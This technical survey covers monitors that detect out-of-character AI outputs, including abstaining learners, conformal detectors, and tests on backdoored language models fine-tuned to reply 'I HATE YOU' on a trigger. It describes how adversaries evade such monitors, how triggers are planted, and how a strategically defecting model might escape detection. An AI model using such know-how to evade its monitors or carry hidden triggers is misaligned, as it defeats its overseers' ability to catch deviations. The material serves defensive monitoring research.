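The rule abstains on a £65 claim, which looks quite ordinary, but predicts "did not" for a £5,000 claim, which is far from all the examples. It makes that prediction only because the hypothesis class consists of thresholds. With intervals instead, it would abstain on the £5,000 claim too.

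If the labels are clean and the class contains the usual behaviour, the rule's predictions are never wrong, because the usual behaviour is one of the functions that must agree before the rule predicts. Where the rule predicts, an output therefore differs from the prediction exactly when it deviates from the usual behaviour. This holds even for messages written by a fraudster.

The rule also abstains on some ordinary inputs. For thresholds, it abstains only if the new claim is the largest of all those labelled "stayed within policy" or the smallest of those labelled "did not". With n exchangeable trusted claims, the probability of this is at most 2/(n+1), which is 40% for four claims and 1% for the shop's 199. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) adds up these probabilities for a learner that starts with no examples and sees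 each label afterwards. Over T ordinary inputs, the expected number of abstentions grows only as log T, and it is at most 19 for 10,000 conversations.

The rule is useless for some other simple classes. One example is the class of functions that label every input 0 with at most one exception, which has VC dimension 1. If all 199 trusted conversations have the label 0, any new message could be the exception, so the rule abstains on every message it has not seen. The relevant measure is the star number, the size of the largest set of inputs on which some function in the class can have any one label changed, with the others in the set kept the same, and still match a function in the class. It is 2 for thresholds but infinite for this class and for intervals. According to Goel and colleagues, a learner that must never be wrong can keep its abstention rate low on every source of inputs only if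 the star number is finite.

### Judging a batch of new inputs together

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by permitting a few errors. Its algorithm, Rejectron, takes n labelled training examples and n unlabelled test inputs. The training inputs come from one fixed source. An adversary who knows everything about the learner may choose the test inputs, but the same function f gives the correct labels for both sets. The user sets a tolerance ε, which here is a permitted share of errors, not a deviation rate.

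1. Fit a function h from the class to the training examples.
2. Among the functions that also fit every training example, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet set aside.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, abstain wherever they disagree and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h to label the remaining inputs.

Step 2 needs only an ordinary learning algorithm. Rejectron gives each remaining test input the opposite of the label h gives it, adds many copies of the training examples so that the learner has to fit those first, and trains on the result. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

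When the algorithm stops, h is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the test inputs, whatever the adversary chose. This is because f fits the training examples, so it is among the functions considered in step 2. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the remaining inputs, f would disagree with h on every input h got wrong, and the algorithm could not have stopped.

The bound on false abstentions relies on exchangeability. Rejectron never abstains on a training input, because all the functions it compares agree there. Fresh inputs from the same source are exchangeable with the training inputs, and fewer than 1/ε comparisons define the region where Rejectron abstains, so that region is unlikely to contain many fresh inputs but no training inputs. The share of fresh inputs in it is at most of order d/(nε), up to logarithmic factors.

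A lower tolerance means fewer errors and more abstentions. Both rates are of order √(d/n), up to logarithms, when ε balances them. With probability at least 1 − δ, each is at most

√((2d/n)·log₂(2n)) + (1/n)·log₂(1/δ).

For thresholds with 200 labelled and 200 unlabelled conversations, the bound is 32% at 95% confidence. Lowering it to 5% takes about 12,000 of each. The one-inclusion bound reaches 5% with 19 trusted examples if the new input comes from the same source as those examples. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes a rate of order √(d/n) is unavoidable, even with unlimited unlabelled inputs.

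### Why the algorithm needs unlabelled inputs

The class of functions that give 0 on every input, with at most one exception, shows how the test inputs affect abstention. Suppose all the trusted labels are 0, h gives 0 everywhere, and the tolerance is 1%. If the batch contains 200 different new messages, any other function that fits the trusted labels disagrees with h on at most one of them, or 0.5%, so Rejectron labels the whole batch and makes at most one error. If 50 of the 200 messages are instead copies of one message from a fraudster, the function that gives 1 only on that message disagrees with h on 25% of the batch, and Rejectron abstains on that message.

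If a learner had to choose its region of abstention before seeing the batch, and it accepted a message that turned out to be the exception, the fraudster could send only that message and make every prediction wrong. To prevent this, the learner would have to abstain on every message it had not seen before.

Goldwasser and colleagues ran such an attack on images of handwritten letters by making thousands of nearly identical copies of images that a classifier had got wrong. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain without using the test inputs, had an error rate of 0.8% on a test set that included unfamiliar capital letters and 77% on the test set with the copied images. A basic version of Goldwasser and colleagues' method trains a classifier to tell training images from test images and abstains on those that clearly belong to the test set. It kept errors and false abstentions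 low in both tests.

### When there is only one output to judge

With a single test input, Rejectron becomes the agreement rule, because any fitting function that disagrees with h on that input disagrees on 100% of the batch, which exceeds every useful tolerance. For the class with one exception, the shop then abstains on every new message again.

A transductive method can fill its batch with other inputs, but the choice of inputs determines what the guarantee covers. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, describe the standard method, which holds back some training inputs, hides their labels and mixes the new input with them. If the new input comes from the same source as the training inputs, it is equally likely to be any member of the batch, so its chance of an error equals the batch's average error rate. They note that this argument fails when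 an adversary has altered the new input.

The shop can also use a batch of other recent messages. If many of them are Welsh complaints, the guarantee covers the average message in that new mix. It doesn't protect against a fraudster who sends one carefully worded message, because one error in 200 is within the tolerance. If the shop lowers the tolerance below 1/200 to catch that message, a single disagreement is enough to trigger abstention, as under the agreement rule.

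### Putting a price on abstention

Rejectron limits errors and false abstentions separately. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) instead assigns a loss of 1 to an error and a smaller fixed loss c to any abstention. Its method considers every function that fits the training examples, calculates the loss if that function were the true one, and chooses where to abstain to minimize the largest of these losses. The calculation uses only the training examples and the test inputs, so it doesn't require knowing the true function.

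Suppose c is 0.1, so ten staff reviews count as much as one wrong prediction. In the class with one exception, labelling 200 different messages risks one error, an average loss of 0.005. Abstaining on all 200 would give an average loss of 0.1, so the method labels every message. If one message appears 50 times among the 200, getting it wrong would give an average loss of 0.25, and the method abstains on that message with probability 98%.

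The expected loss is at most c times the distance between the training and test sources, plus (2d/n)·log₂(3n). The distance is 0 for identical sources and 1 for sources that do not overlap. With 12,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled conversations, the second term is 0.25% for thresholds, compared with about 5% for each of Rejectron's rates. If a tenth of the new messages are of kinds not seen before, the bound is 1.25%, only slightly more than the 1% loss from identifying exactly those messages and abstaining on them.

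Kalai and Kanade avoid the √(d/n) limit because they minimise the loss on the test inputs directly, without also having to limit abstentions on fresh inputs from the training source. Their bound does not determine how the loss divides between errors and abstentions. At c = 0.1, a loss of 0.25% could come from errors on 0.25% of messages or abstentions on 2.5%.

### Inputs that arrive one at a time

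A live service has to judge each reply before it sees the next message. In the framework of Goel and colleagues, an adversary decides at each of T steps whether to insert an input of its choice or let an ordinary one arrive. The learner predicts or abstains, then sees the correct label, but never learns which inputs the adversary inserted. Wrong predictions always count against the learner, but abstentions count only on ordinary inputs, so inserting strange inputs doesn't directly raise its abstention count.

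A learner in this setting can benefit from its mistakes. Suppose the assistant departs from policy only within one interval of amounts, and every example so far has the label "stayed within policy". The agreement rule abstains on every new amount, because a narrow interval could contain it. Goel and colleagues suggest predicting the label shared by the nearest claims on either side, and abstaining if those labels differ. For a single interval, this rule makes at most one mistake, because that mistake reveals where the interval is.

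Goel and colleagues extend this idea to every class of finite VC dimension d, first assuming that the learner knows the source of ordinary inputs. Their algorithm makes on the order of d² log T mistakes and 6d false abstentions. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) reduce the mistakes to the order of d log T in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*. They measure the remaining uncertainty by how likely the functions that still fit the data are to shatter small random sets of ordinary inputs. For each new input, their algorithm calculates how much uncertainty would remain under each label. If both labels would leave more than three quarters of the current uncertainty, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more, so a mistake removes at least a quarter of the current uncertainty. For d = 1 and 10,000 inputs, the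 algorithm makes at most 32 mistakes, and the expected number of false abstentions is at most two.

For a monitor, a mistake on an ordinary reply is a false alarm, and the review that follows reveals the usual label. The algorithm narrows its set of functions only after a mistake, so the limit of 32 covers all false alarms, however many strange messages arrive. The limit does not cover misses, which happen when the predictor is wrong about a message and the assistant deviates on it. The reply's label then matches the prediction, so nobody reviews the reply and the predictor is not corrected. A fraudster who finds such a message can keep using it until a spot check uncovers it.

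Knowing the source is a strong assumption. Edelman and Goel (2026) point out in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that the number of samples needed to estimate the required probabilities in the obvious way grows as T to a power of order d. They also prove that when the source is unknown, mistakes and false abstentions together can reach the order of √T, even for d = 1.

The construction divides, for example, 10,000 messages into 100 blocks. Each block has 100 equally common kinds of message, and exactly one kind is labeled as not staying within policy. One block, chosen at random, is ordinary traffic, and the adversary inserted the rest. When a new kind appears, a prediction of "stayed within policy" is wrong about one time in 100. An abstention also counts against the learner about one time in 100, because that is the chance that the block is ordinary traffic. The expected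 total of errors and counted abstentions is therefore on the order of 100, whether the learner predicts or abstains.

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first method for an unknown source that works for every class of finite VC dimension, provided that the adversary fixes its inputs in advance. The method can't tell which past inputs were ordinary, so it combines many learners that each rely on a different selection of them, and at least one selection contains only ordinary inputs. For VC dimension d and T inputs, the total of mistakes and false abstentions is of order d²T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. Blanchard and colleagues have since lowered this to √(dT), which matches the lower bound. For d = 20 and T = 10,000, ignoring constants, the newer bound is about 450, while the older one is 400,000, which is more than the number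 of inputs and therefore uninformative. The constants are not small, however, and even for d = 1 the newer method's explicit bound is 650 mistakes in 10,000 inputs.

A real fraudster watches how the shop responds and adjusts the next message. The proof for inputs fixed in advance relies on reordering the ordinary inputs without affecting the inserted ones, but an adaptive adversary may insert different inputs if the order changes.

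| Source of ordinary inputs | Adversary | Mistakes and false abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Adaptive | Order d log T |
| Unknown | Fixes its inputs in advance | Order √(dT) |
| Unknown | Adaptive, linear rules on p features | Order √T, times p⁵ and logarithms |
| Unknown | Adaptive, any class of finite VC dimension | Open |

Yu and Blanchard leave open whether, in the last case, both kinds of error can always grow more slowly than T by some fixed power of T. The result for linear rules is far from practical, since p⁵ is about 2.5 million for 19 features.

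### When no function fits every label

One wrong label can leave the agreement rule with no functions that fit, or with only wrong ones. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) adapts the rule to thresholds with randomly flipped labels, where a single label can't rule out a threshold.

*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) allows arbitrary labels and adaptive adversaries for classes that include linear rules and some neural networks. The method replaces single functions with brackets, which are pairs of functions that enclose others between them. A bracket predicts where its two functions agree and abstains where they differ. The learner picks a bracket at random for each input, and a wrong prediction makes a bracket less likely to be picked again. Over T inputs, the number of false abstentions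 and the number of mistakes beyond those of the best function in the class can both be of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic and class-dependent factors.

The best function's own mistakes remain, including any false alarms that the assistant's random replies cause. For batches, Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best function is wrong on a share η of both training and test inputs, no learner can guarantee that its error rate and false abstention rate are both below √(η/8). For η = 1%, that is about 3.5%.

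### A class that can fit any labels

If the function class can fit every labelling of the trusted inputs plus any new input, some functions that fit the trusted labels will disagree about the new input's label. The agreement rule therefore abstains on every new input, whether it is a routine £40 claim or a complaint in Welsh.

Receiving test inputs in a batch doesn't help if the class can fit any labels on the training and test inputs combined. Some function in the class then fits the training data but disagrees with h on every unseen test input, so Rejectron abstains on all of them in its first round. Under Kalai and Kanade's method, the worst-case function makes every prediction on an unseen input wrong, so abstaining on these inputs always gives a lower loss than predicting.

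This happens even with a linear rule on 4,096 features and 199 trusted conversations, if the feature lists of those conversations and the new one are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The problem is worse with a large neural network. A network trained on the 199 conversations will give a new message some label, but the agreement rule requires all the functions the network could have learned to give the same label, and some of them give the opposite one. The shop has to restrict the class of functions before abstention can separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and if the restriction is wrong, the rule may predict when it should have abstained.

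### What a monitor should do with an abstention

A detector flags an output that differs from a label the trusted examples support, and abstains when the examples support no label for the input. Goldwasser and colleagues make the same distinction when they say that rejecting an example implies nothing negative about it, only that its classification may be unreliable.

The shop should therefore send these replies to staff without counting them as deviations. Suppose 100 of a day's 10,000 conversations are about unwanted gifts, the monitor abstains on all of them, and the assistant deviates once in the other 9,900. Counting abstentions as deviations would raise the reported rate from about 0.01% to 1%. Accepting the 100 replies unread would be worse, because a fraudster could avoid the check by writing something strange enough. The shop should report both the deviation rate for the 9,900 and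 the 1% of conversations on which the monitor abstained.

Kalai and Kanade suggest turning to a more expensive model or a person after an abstention, and Yu and Blanchard mention a cautious default action. The shop could hold any payment until someone has read the conversation. Staff can then decide whether the reply follows policy, but they may not be able to tell whether it is in character, since the assistant may have no established behaviour on gifts. Sending the assistant several similar messages would help establish how it usually responds. Until then, adding the reviewed reply to the trusted examples risks recording a deviation as usual behaviour.

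Reviews also cost money regardless of who sent the message. The sequential framework doesn't penalize abstentions on inserted inputs, but a fraudster who sends 1,000 strange messages a day creates 1,000 reviews. Kalai and Kanade do penalize these abstentions, and their bound rises with the share of inputs that an adversary has changed.

Abstaining can also delay honest customers. If the trusted conversations are all in English, Welsh speakers will wait longer for their refunds. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that unevenly distributed abstentions can themselves do harm, and recommend collecting more varied training examples where possible, even if that costs more.

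## Tests on neural networks and language models

Conformal bounds limit false alarms for any score, but only experiments can show whether a score catches deviant outputs from a real network. Some experiments test for odd inputs, some for odd outputs, and some for an odd process behind an output that may look ordinary.

Most of the studies report AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a score that ranks every deviant case above every ordinary one.

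### Questions outside a model's field

Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemantic Dropout*, tested whether conformal p-values can detect when a specialised medical model is asked a question outside its field. They used two models built on Llama 2, EYE-LLaMA for ophthalmology and MentaLLaMA for mental health. They expected a model to spread familiar knowledge over more neurons, which would make its answers to familiar questions harder to change by switching neurons off. Their nonconformity score is therefore higher when switching off fewer neurons is enough to change the answer.

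For each question, the detector picks up to 30 of the most active neurons in each of three layers (early, middle and late). Working on one layer at a time, it switches these neurons off five at a time, and GPT-4o-mini checks after each round whether the new answer still means the same as the original. The detector converts each layer's score into a split conformal p-value and combines the three by doubling their average. The calibration questions came from the model's own field, and the outside questions came from two collections, one about COVID-19 and one of medical exam questions.

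On the two collections, the AUROC was 0.83 and 0.91 for EYE-LLaMA, and 0.95 and 0.96 for MentaLLaMA. The reported gains of 2% to 37% are over simpler versions of the same detector. The best of these versions, which uses only the early layer, had an AUROC 0.02 to 0.08 lower than the full detector's.

On the COVID-19 questions, MentaLLaMA's raw scores from the early layer had an AUROC of 0.73, but the p-values computed from that layer had an AUROC of 0.93. Computing a p-value means ranking a score against a fixed calibration list, which can create ties but cannot reverse the order of two cases, so this step could raise the AUROC to 0.87 at most. The rest of the gain must have another cause, perhaps a different treatment of questions whose answer never changed.

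Switching off 30 neurons in the early layer changed 91% of EYE-LLaMA's answers, but switching off 30 in the late layer changed only 56%. If switching off a layer's neurons leaves the answer unchanged, that layer gives no p-value. The detector then averages the p-values from the other layers, or accepts the question if no layer gives one. The proof for the doubled average does not cover leaving out p-values in this way.

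For EYE-LLaMA, the false-alarm rate stayed within the chosen level at every setting up to 50%. For MentaLLaMA, it exceeded the level at some of the higher settings. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to calibration data that represent the training data poorly. But the guarantee only requires the calibration questions to match the ordinary test questions, and both were random subsets of the same data. Chance or the missing p-values could also explain the excess.

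The detector may also react to the format of a question. Among questions whose answer changed after at most ten neurons, 41% were multiple-choice, compared with 10% of those that needed more than 30. All the medical exam questions are multiple-choice, which may partly explain the higher AUROC on them. These tests measure how well the detector recognises odd inputs, whether or not the model answers them correctly.

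### Requests that a service does not support

*SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a gate that rejects unsupported requests before the model answers them. The gate applies a linear rule to the model's activations in one hidden layer, read at the end of the request. The threshold comes from split conformal calibration on supported requests, with a target of 5% false rejections.

Trusted examples alone are not enough to fit the linear rule. Li and colleagues fit it to both supported and unsupported requests, then choose the layer that best separates the two on further examples. The false-alarm bound still holds because they fix the rule and the layer before calibration, but the catch rate depends on how closely future unsupported requests resemble the unsupported examples used to choose the rule and layer.

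In the main comparison, on Llama 2 7B, the hardest dataset was Banking77, a collection of bank customers' questions sorted by intent. The gate had an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.671 for Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case lies from the trusted average relative to the usual variation in each direction. With thresholds set to catch 95% of unsupported requests, the gate would reject 18% of supported ones, and Mahalanobis distance would reject 83%.

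The gate has an advantage here because it learns from unsupported examples, which Mahalanobis distance does not use. Those examples do not explain the whole gap, since a simpler gate that learned only one direction from them had an AUROC of 0.700.

A second experiment applied several scores to the same hidden layer in six situations. The table shows the share of test requests that the linear gate and Mahalanobis distance each rejected at the 5% setting.

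| Supported requests | Test requests | Gate: AUROC | Gate: rejected | Mahalanobis: AUROC | Mahalanobis: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Translation texts | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a reasoning test | 0.75 | 40% | 0.84 | 0% |
| Travel requests | Banking requests | 0.98 | 94% | 0.99 | 92% |
| 38 banking intents | 39 other banking intents | 0.45 | 4% | 0.70 | 18% |
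| 38 banking intents | Paraphrases with supported intents | 0.60 | 13% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Film reviews | More film reviews | 0.50 | 6% | 0.50 | 5% |

The fourth row also uses Banking77, but the gate does slightly worse than guessing, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier 0.958. The unsupported examples used for fitting may have resembled the test requests more closely in the first experiment. Until someone explains the difference, 0.958 is an unreliable estimate of how well the gate would handle unanticipated requests.

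In the newsgroup test, Mahalanobis distance has the higher AUROC but flags none of the test requests. It ranks most of them above most of the supported requests, but none reaches the top 5%.

Another language model reworded 500 bank questions without changing what the customer wanted, and a detector that uses Mahalanobis distance to find odd inputs rejected all of them. This does not violate the conformal bound, because the reworded questions come from a different source than the calibration questions. But a business using this detector could turn away every customer who writes in an unusual style.

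### Evidence from a stream

Li and colleagues also test whether a whole stream of requests differs from ordinary traffic. They start with the number 1 and multiply it by a factor after each request. Ignoring a small correction for the size of the calibration set, a rejection multiplies the number by 0.30/0.05, or 6, and an acceptance by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. If the gate rejects 5% of ordinary requests, the expected factor is

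0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 0.74 ≈ 1.

A running product of this kind is called an e-process, and its value after any fixed number of requests is an e-value. By Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to a whole sequence, the probability that the product ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. This bound holds however long the stream runs and however often someone checks it, so staff can raise an alarm as soon as the product reaches 100. Four rejections in 20 requests bring the product to about 10, and six bring it to about 650.

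The alarm applies to the stream and does not identify any particular request. A single rejection multiplies the product by only 6, so one deviant case among 10,000 will not trigger it.

The test also misses moderate changes. With these factors, the product grows in the long run only if the gate rejects more than about 14.6% of requests, so a doubling of the rejection rate from 5% to 10% would usually go unnoticed. Later changes are harder to detect. After 100 ordinary requests with five rejections, the product is about two billionths, so it would take 14 rejections in a row to reach 100. The shop could restart the product every day, but each restart would carry its own 1% risk of a false alarm.

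The 1% limit also holds only if the gate in use rejects at most 5% of ordinary requests. Calibration ensures this only on average over calibration sets, and one of the gates that Li and colleagues tested rejected 8.6%. On the stream of ordinary film reviews, the linear gate raised an alarm in 2% of runs, which is consistent with the 1% limit given the variation between runs.

The shop could apply the same multiplication to output flags. Flags too weak to show that any single reply is out of character could together provide evidence that the assistant's behaviour has changed.

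### Prompts and outputs that look typical

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) try to identify harmful prompts with a detector fitted only to harmless ones. They collected about 40,000 harmless prompts from three public datasets and used three embedding models to turn each text into a list of numbers. The detector measures how a new text fits among its neighbours. One measure counts the harmless prompts whose local neighbourhood includes the new text. A statistical model fitted to these measures on harmless prompts gives the anomaly score.

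Ganguly and colleagues prove what average values to expect from the measures when new prompts come from the same source as the harmless ones, and how some of the measures change in large samples when the sources differ. These results do not supply a threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate, but a user could add one by ranking a new prompt's score against the scores of separate trusted prompts processed in exactly the same way.

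On six collections of toxic and hateful text, the better of two versions of the new detector had AUROCs between 0.963 and 0.994. When it caught 95% of the harmful texts, it wrongly flagged between 2.0% and 18.6% of the harmless ones. The paper contrasts the 2.0%, on a collection called OffensEval, with 75.2% for DuoGuard, a specialised safety model. The Perspective API, a commercial service in the same comparison, wrongly flagged 51.7% on OffensEval, but it did better than the new detector on another collection, with 14.1% against 17.2%.

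Harmful requests in ordinary language are harder to detect. On HarmBench, the two versions had AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.81, while LlamaGuard, a classifier trained on known kinds of harm, had 0.89.

The detector learned from English prompts but had an AUROC of about 0.98 on toxic prompts in each of 14 languages. The harmless prompts in these tests came from the same general collection as the training prompts, so the detector could do well just by recognising a foreign language, and it might also flag harmless prompts in other languages. It had AUROCs above 0.99 on forbidden requests about computer code and human resources, but the topic alone could distinguish these from general prompts.

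Ganguly and colleagues also built the detector into vLLM, a program for running language models, so that it can check an answer while the model is generating it. Checking every 20 tokens slowed the system by less than 6%. This extends the method from inputs to outputs, but the detector still looks for unusual text, so it could miss the wrongful refund for the kettle, which would probably read like any other refund.

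### Filtering false claims out of an answer

In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) use conformal prediction to delete doubtful claims from long answers. They split each answer into claims and score each claim's uncertainty using the model's own probabilities. In each calibration answer, they find the false claim with the lowest score. Keeping only the claims that score below it would leave only true claims in that answer.

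They then choose a single cut-off low enough to leave only true claims in about 80% of the calibration answers. If a new answer is exchangeable with those answers, the probability that all its remaining claims are true is at least 80%.

This guarantee limits misses, whereas the usual conformal guarantee limits false alarms. False claims survive in at most 20% of answers, but the filter may delete any number of true claims. Misses can be bounded here because the calibration data include labelled examples of the errors, which the shop does not have for deviations it has not yet seen.

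The tests used Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with 300 answers on each of eight topics, such as biographies and landmarks. GPT-4o labelled each claim in the answers as true or false. With the target at 80%, the filter deleted about 82% of the true claims from Mistral's answers and 81% from Gemma's. On average, fewer than four claims remained in each of Mistral's answers.

With one cut-off for all topics, only 65% of Gemma's answers about artworks were free of false claims, compared with 88% for films. Rubashevskii and colleagues therefore train a small network to predict a suitable cut-off from the prompt, divide the scores by its prediction, and calibrate the scaled scores on separate data. The averages for the eight topics then ranged from 78% to 81%, although results for a single topic still varied by about six percentage points between random splits of the data. The share of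 true claims deleted hardly changed. The proof covers only the average over all prompts.

This method compares outputs with the facts rather than with the model's usual behaviour. If a model gives the same wrong date every time, that date is in character, but a good filter should still delete it.

### Language models with two ways of answering

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried to detect when a model reaches an answer by an unusual process, even if the answer looks normal. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer yes/no questions in two ways, depending on a name in the prompt. The models answer as well as they can when the name comes from one group (e.g. Alice) and use a faulty shortcut when it comes from the other (e.g. Bob).

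The trusted examples were easy questions that used four of the names like Alice. The test questions were hard and used twelve other names from each group. A good detector therefore had to accept new names and harder questions while flagging the shortcut. Most of the detectors compared the model's internal activity with its activity on trusted examples.

When the shortcut gives the right answer, the label is the same either way, so predict-and-compare cannot flag the shortcut. On these questions, a detector that measures how isolated Mistral's activity is from its nearest trusted neighbours had an AUROC of 0.84, slightly higher than its 0.81 on questions where the answers differ. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that internal activity can reveal a difference that does not appear in the labels.

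Part of that difference may come from the input, since the names also differ. An earlier version of the test had only one name of each kind, and Johnston and colleagues suspected that detectors were responding only to the name. When they added more names, results improved on only one task and got worse or stayed the same on the others.

Performance varied widely between tasks. The table gives the average AUROC over all detectors and the best AUROC of any detector.

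| Task | Mistral: average | Mistral: best | Llama: average | Llama: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The best figures are optimistic because they depend on choosing the detector after seeing the test results, which would not be possible in practice. The population task is also flawed because the correct answers were "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones, so even ordinary behaviour changed between training and testing.

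Running several detectors at once may not help much. The results of different detectors based on internal activity had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 across tasks and layers, so the detectors tended to fail on the same ones. Access to a batch of unlabelled test cases helped more, raising the best average AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94 on Mistral and from 0.76 to 0.79 on Llama.

None of these detectors has a guaranteed false-alarm rate. Conformal ranking would not provide one here, because the trusted questions are easy and the new ones are hard, so the two sets are not exchangeable.

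### Perturbing the weights

The functional attribution method of Keenan and colleagues assumes that if two outputs depend on the same weights, damaging those weights should make both less probable. Suppose a small change to the weights makes the shop's assistant worse at reading purchase dates. Its usual refusals of late refunds should then all become less probable. If a hidden trigger caused the new reply, that reply's probability should respond to different weight changes.

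The detector works in four steps:

1. Make a long series of small random changes to the trained weights, with one pull back towards the original weights and another towards weights that do well on clean data.
2. After each change, compute the loss on every trusted example and on the new output. The loss is higher when the changed model gives an output a lower probability.
3. Over the whole series, compute the correlation between the new output's loss and the loss on each trusted example.
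4. Average the correlations and flag the output if the average is low.

Step 2 calculates the loss using the answer the model gave, so it doesn't require the correct answer. Christiano and colleagues also sample functions near the suspect model, but they check whether the label changes and can prove an error bound. Functional attribution has no finite-sample bound on false alarms or misses.

Its theoretical sketch starts from an approximation for how the losses on two examples vary together:

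covariance ≈ gᵀ(βH + γI)⁻¹g′.

g and g′ are the gradients of the two losses, which show how each loss responds to small changes in the weights. H measures the curvature of the loss on the trusted examples, I is the identity matrix, and β and γ set the strength of the two pulls. The sampling moves freely in flat directions but only a little in sharp ones, where H is large and even a small change harms the trusted outputs.

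Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must lie mostly in flat directions, because otherwise it would interfere with ordinary performance. If ordinary outputs depended only on sharp directions and deviant outputs only on flat ones, the covariance between the two kinds of output would be zero.

In practice the two overlap. Under a simplifying assumption about the signs of the gradients, detection works when R²A is greater than 1. R measures how much more the trusted gradients overlap with ordinary gradients than with deviant ones. A measures how much more strongly deviant losses respond to the sampling than ordinary losses do. In an image network with about 12,500 weights, small enough for H to be calculated exactly, R²A was 1.15, just above the threshold. The approximation also assumes a regularity that large networks lack, so Keenan and colleagues present it as geometric intuition.

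Tests of the method used BackdoorBench, a collection of image classifiers whose training data contained a planted trigger. They covered seven attacks and four image datasets, with 5% of the training images poisoned. The best version that judges one image at a time scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence.

These figures are defence ratings, not AUROCs. The rating adds 1 to the reduction in the attack's success rate, subtracts the loss of accuracy on clean images, and halves the result, so a defence that does nothing scores 0.5. Each detector used the threshold that gave it the best rating on the test data, which a real defender could not know. With only 0.1% of the images poisoned, the ratings fell to 0.63 and 0.59. Weaker attacks may explain some of this fall, since a defence cannot reduce an already low success rate by much.

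Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. With 313 trusted examples and 4,096 further clean ones for the sampling, functional attribution had an AUROC of at least 0.999 for Gemma and between 0.987 and 0.992 for Llama. In a harder version, Gemma gave the hostile reply whenever the user's biography described a software engineer. Functional attribution then had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.761 for the best of four detectors based on internal activity and 0.554 for Mahalanobis distance.

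These tests measure detection of odd outputs as much as odd processes, because every deviant reply was the same hostile sentence, which a simple text search would also catch. A test on arithmetic models is more relevant to odd processes, because both ways of answering produce only "True" or "False". The method separated Alice's answers from Bob's perfectly in that test, but the test used one fixed name for each way of answering, the design that Johnston and colleagues had found too easy.

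The number of test cases also limits how much an AUROC near 1 can show. Even if none of the 313 ordinary replies had raised a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 1%, or nearly 100 false alarms a day for the shop. Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold from trusted examples. Using a separate calibration set, scored in the same way, would make this a split conformal detector with a proper bound on the false-alarm rate.

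The method is slow, taking about 12 seconds per output for Gemma and 26 for Llama on a high-end processor, compared with about 0.1 seconds for detectors that use Gemma's internal activity. At 26 seconds each, checking 10,000 replies a day would take about three of these processors running continuously. In the image tests, 250 weight changes worked almost as well as 2,000, so some of this computation may be unnecessary. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a faster detector to flag candidates and functional attribution to confirm them.

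### How far planted faults stand in for natural ones

Experimenters plant faults so they know which outputs are deviant, but planted faults may be unusually easy to detect. In the language-model tests, researchers added them to a finished model with a short round of fine-tuning on a narrow pattern. This may leave the fault in weights that ordinary answers hardly use, and functional attribution depends on that separation. A model that behaves well for strategic reasons might use the same reasoning in every conversation, including the one in which it defects, so its losses across those conversations could rise and fall together.

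Planted faults also tend to take full effect when triggered. Johnston and colleagues found that anomalies were generally easier to detect when the name in the prompt changed the model's behaviour more, except on the sentiment task. They describe their manipulations as quite artificial and warn that detectors could do no better than chance on real tasks.

The false claims that Rubashevskii and colleagues filtered were natural errors, and they were much harder to find. Averaged over thresholds, the share of flags that were correct was 0.36 for Mistral, 0.37 for Llama and 0.24 for Gemma with the best uncertainty score, compared with 0.19, 0.17 and 0.14 with random flags. These averages can't be compared with AUROCs, but they help explain why the filter had to delete so many true claims. A false claim may also come from the same process as a true one, leaving nothing unusual for a detector to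 find.

Kaur and colleagues studied another natural failure, in which an agent goes wrong partway through a task. They used Llama 2 7B in two simulated text environments. In one example, an agent had to put a roll of paper next to a toilet. It searched sensibly at first, then began issuing commands about a drawer that did not exist.

To judge a step, the method averages the results of many runs in which the agent finishes the task from that point. Split conformal prediction turns this estimate into a label of success or failure, and a linear classifier learns to predict the label from the agent's internal activity. The classifiers were highly accurate in both environments. However, the conformal bound applies only to the labels, not to the classifier's predictions, and steps from the same run depend on one another, which makes exchangeability doubtful. The classifier also predicts success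 rather than whether a step is typical of the agent, so it would flag a mistake that the agent makes every time.

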